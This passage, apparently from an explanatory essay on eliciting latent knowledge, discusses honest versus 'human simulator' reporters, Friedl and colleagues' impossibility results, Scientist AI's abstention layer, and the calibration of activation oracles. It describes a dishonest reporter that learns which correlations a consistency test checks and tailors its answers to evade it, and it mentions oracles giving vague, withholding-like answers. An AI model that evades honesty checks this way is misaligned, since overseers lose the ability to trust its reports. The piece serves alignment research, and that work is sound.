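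The test does not work on the other two readings, because both reporters would answer "undetermined" about tampering, about safety and about the two together. Even when reporters give probabilities, the test is not decisive. Christiano and colleagues describe how a dishonest reporter could learn which correlations the test checks for and adjust its answers to remove them.

### Honesty as a best guess

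Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose nodes stand for chance events, decisions and rewards, and whose arrows stand for influence and for the information available to a decision. In a diagram of the vault, the diamond's location influences the video, and the reporter and a human evaluator both see the video. The reward depends on the reporter's answer and the evaluator's judgement. No arrow leads directly from the diamond to the reward, because the evaluator can't see the diamond itself.

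They prove two main results, under some technical conditions. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that earns the highest possible reward is an "evaluation simulator", a generalised version of the human simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. Both favour the same answers in training, so a system that pursues the second performs perfectly there and goes wrong only later.

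The second result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it applies only to training methods that do not distinguish between systems that perform equally well. It does not rule out methods that favour honest systems in some other way, such as by penalising complexity or computing time. Christiano and colleagues devote much of their effort to such penalties, although they find counterexamples to the simple ones.

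Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the value the system considers most probable. By this definition, "safe" is the honest answer for both plan A and plan B, so even a perfectly honest reporter would not reveal the difference between them.

Honest answers in this sense can also contradict each other. Suppose a system's credences for the three lockers are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If asked which locker the parcel is in, it should say "locker 1". If asked whether the parcel is in locker 1, it should say "no", because its credence that the parcel is elsewhere is 0.6. It should also say "no" when asked about each of the other two lockers, like a model that answers "no" to every number from 1 to 10.

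Friedl and colleagues note that when several values are possible, a question could ask for the system's best guess, its credence in each value, the expected value (if the values are numbers), or whether it believes any particular value is the right one. They choose the best guess because it is conceptually simpler and because chatbots usually make plain assertions. Asking for credences fits the probabilistic reading. Asking whether the system believes any particular value is right fits the other two readings, and in the parcel example the answer would be no. Developers who want honest systems have to decide which of these questions they are asking, since an honest answer to one can mislead someone who meant another.

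### Truth under the wrong interpretation

Reporters other than the human simulator can also fit the labels and be wrong. A reporter has to connect words such as "diamond" with parts of the predictor's state, and some incorrect connections may also make every labelled answer true. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem gives a reason to expect this. Every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation, and the standard proof constructs one from the sentences alone. A large network has many internal states that a reporter could attach words to, so training could find an interpretation that makes the teacher's answers true but connects "diamond" to something unrelated.

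Consider a predictor with three internal states, one for each locker, and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to match the states to the names "locker 1", "locker 2" and "locker 3". Under all six, the sentence "the parcel is in exactly one locker" is true and the credences are coherent. If a labelled case links one state to locker 1, two matchings remain, the right one and one that swaps lockers 2 and 3. A label for either of the other states then identifies the right matching. A real network allows vastly more interpretations, including ones that are right in every labelled case and wrong elsewhere.

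A coherent interpretation can therefore still be wrong, just as consistency did not guarantee that contrast-consistent search would find the truth. Testing calibration would reveal a wrong interpretation only where someone can check the answers. Researchers could also study how the predictor uses its internal states in computation and train the reporter on what they find, so that only interpretations that fit the predictor's structure are acceptable. This depends on methods for understanding networks, which are still far from complete.

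A more cautious approach is to apply the supervaluational idea to the interpretations and trust only what all the plausible ones agree on. Christiano and colleagues give similar practical advice, which is to train many reporters in different ways and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. Here "undetermined" would mean that the reporters disagree, not that the predictor is uncertain. The reporters could also all agree because they are all human simulators.

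### Training for coherent probabilities

The research organisation LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a design that adopts the probabilistic reading from the start. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that assigns probabilities to a vast set of statements in ordinary language. Training pushes these probabilities towards a Bayesian posterior, the result of updating a prior on a fixed body of data. As Potash explains, the training objective penalises inconsistent probabilities and reaches its minimum only at that posterior. Current models, which have not had this training, are coherent in only some tasks.

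The training data separate what people say from what is true. A guard's report would be recorded as "the guard claimed that the diamond is safe", with its source and date. "The diamond is safe" would be a separate statement, usually without a label, and the predictor would have to estimate its probability from how well it explains the guard's claim and everything else. This targets the difference between the human simulator and the direct translator, because predicting what people claim and estimating what is true become separate tasks.

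Abstention is also separate from belief. The predictor always has a probability, and a deployment layer decides whether to release it. The layer outputs "noprediction" if the log-odds of harm from acting exceed the log-odds of harm from abstaining by more than a threshold. Suppose the harm is losing the diamond, and doing nothing carries a 0.2% risk of that. Plan A's risk of 0.1% is 0.69 lower in log-odds, while plan B's risk of 40% is 5.8 higher. With a threshold of 1, the layer would allow plan A and block plan B. An auditor with access to the predictor could still see the 40% risk for plan B, whereas a reporter trained to say "undetermined" may have no such probability to inspect.

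Of these proposals, this one suits open facts best, but it leaves other problems unsolved. Each statement has to be either true or false, so someone has to describe the ground diamond more precisely before the predictor can assess it. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but do not provide a finished algorithm. They also say that the broader pattern of evidence must determine what an unlabelled statement means. This could lead to a wrong interpretation, because the probabilities could be coherent even if "the diamond is safe" tracked something else, such as what a well-informed guard would claim.

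Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. Their theorems about an evaluator apply less directly, because Scientist AI's predictor learns from a fixed dataset and nobody grades its answers about hidden facts. But their more general point still holds, that if two predictors fit the data equally well, the data can't favour the honest one. In a Bayesian design, only the prior can then distinguish them, so the design's safety depends on a prior that favours the intended meaning of statements.

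### Tools that put internal activity into words

Researchers have begun to build components that resemble reporters. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's internal activity. They inserted the recorded activity at placeholder tokens in the trained model's prompt, then added a question in ordinary language.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether such oracles' confidence matches their accuracy. Four oracles had to name a secret word from the activations of models fine-tuned to hint at the word without ever writing it. The paper compares several measures of an oracle's confidence, including the percentage it states, the share of 20 sampled answers that agree, and its probabilities when choosing from a list of 20 words.

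| Oracle | Accuracy, free answer | Calibration error, written percentage | Calibration error, 20 samples | Accuracy, choice from list | Calibration error, choice from list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 0.58 | 0.06 | 65% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 53% | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 0.78 | 0.18 | 59% | 0.09 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 0.56 | 0.13 | 55% | 0.13 |

For each oracle, the accuracy of its free answers and the error of its written percentage add up to almost exactly 1, as we would expect if the oracle wrote a figure near 100% every time. In one pair of examples, the Qwen3.6-27B oracle wrote 100% for both a correct and an incorrect answer, while agreement among the samples was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

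A vague free answer also did not mean that the activity lacked the information. Most wrong free answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password" rather than any of the 20 candidate words. When the researchers made the oracles choose from the list in those cases, the oracles picked the right word a third to a half of the time. Such vague answers resemble withholding, although nothing suggests that the oracles' training rewarded them for hiding the word. Offering a list solves this problem only for an investigator who already knows the possible answers.

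Attempts to reduce vagueness can lead to more invented details. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. Invented details at first became more common as they changed the training, which they attribute to conversational data that taught the oracle to make more specific claims. They also reduce invention by sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree often enough. When a matter is open, this filter could remove the most useful information. If the activity supported locker 1 at 0.6 and locker 2 at 0.4, a strict filter would return nothing.

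In a natural language autoencoder, one model turns the original model's internal activity into a description, another turns the description back into activity, and training rewards them for a close match. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions contain false claims about the text the original model was processing, and further training does not make these claims less frequent. The interpretation problem arises here in practice because a description can be good enough to reconstruct the activity without being true as ordinary English. For example, a description might include "the parcel is in locker 1" even if the original model had left the location open.

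None of these results shows what the tools report about an open matter. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that evaluations of activation oracles use questions with known answers. The secret word is fixed in every test, so 60% agreement measures the oracle's reliability, not the original model's uncertainty. In principle, an oracle could be 95% sure that the original model has a credence of 0.6.

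A test with the parcel could separate these two kinds of uncertainty. Researchers would give a model two versions of the text, one that names the locker and one that says only that the clerk puts 70%, 20% and 10% of parcels in the three lockers. They would have an oracle choose among "locker 1", "locker 2", "locker 3" and "not settled". If the oracle spread its probability widely even when the text named the locker, the uncertainty would be the oracle's own. If it was nearly certain for that version, but for the other version answered "not settled" or gave probabilities near 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it would probably be detecting that the matter was open.

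Even then, the oracle might have reconstructed the text from the activity and worked out the answer itself. To rule this out, the shares would have to come from the model's fine-tuning, as the secret words did, and not from its prompt.
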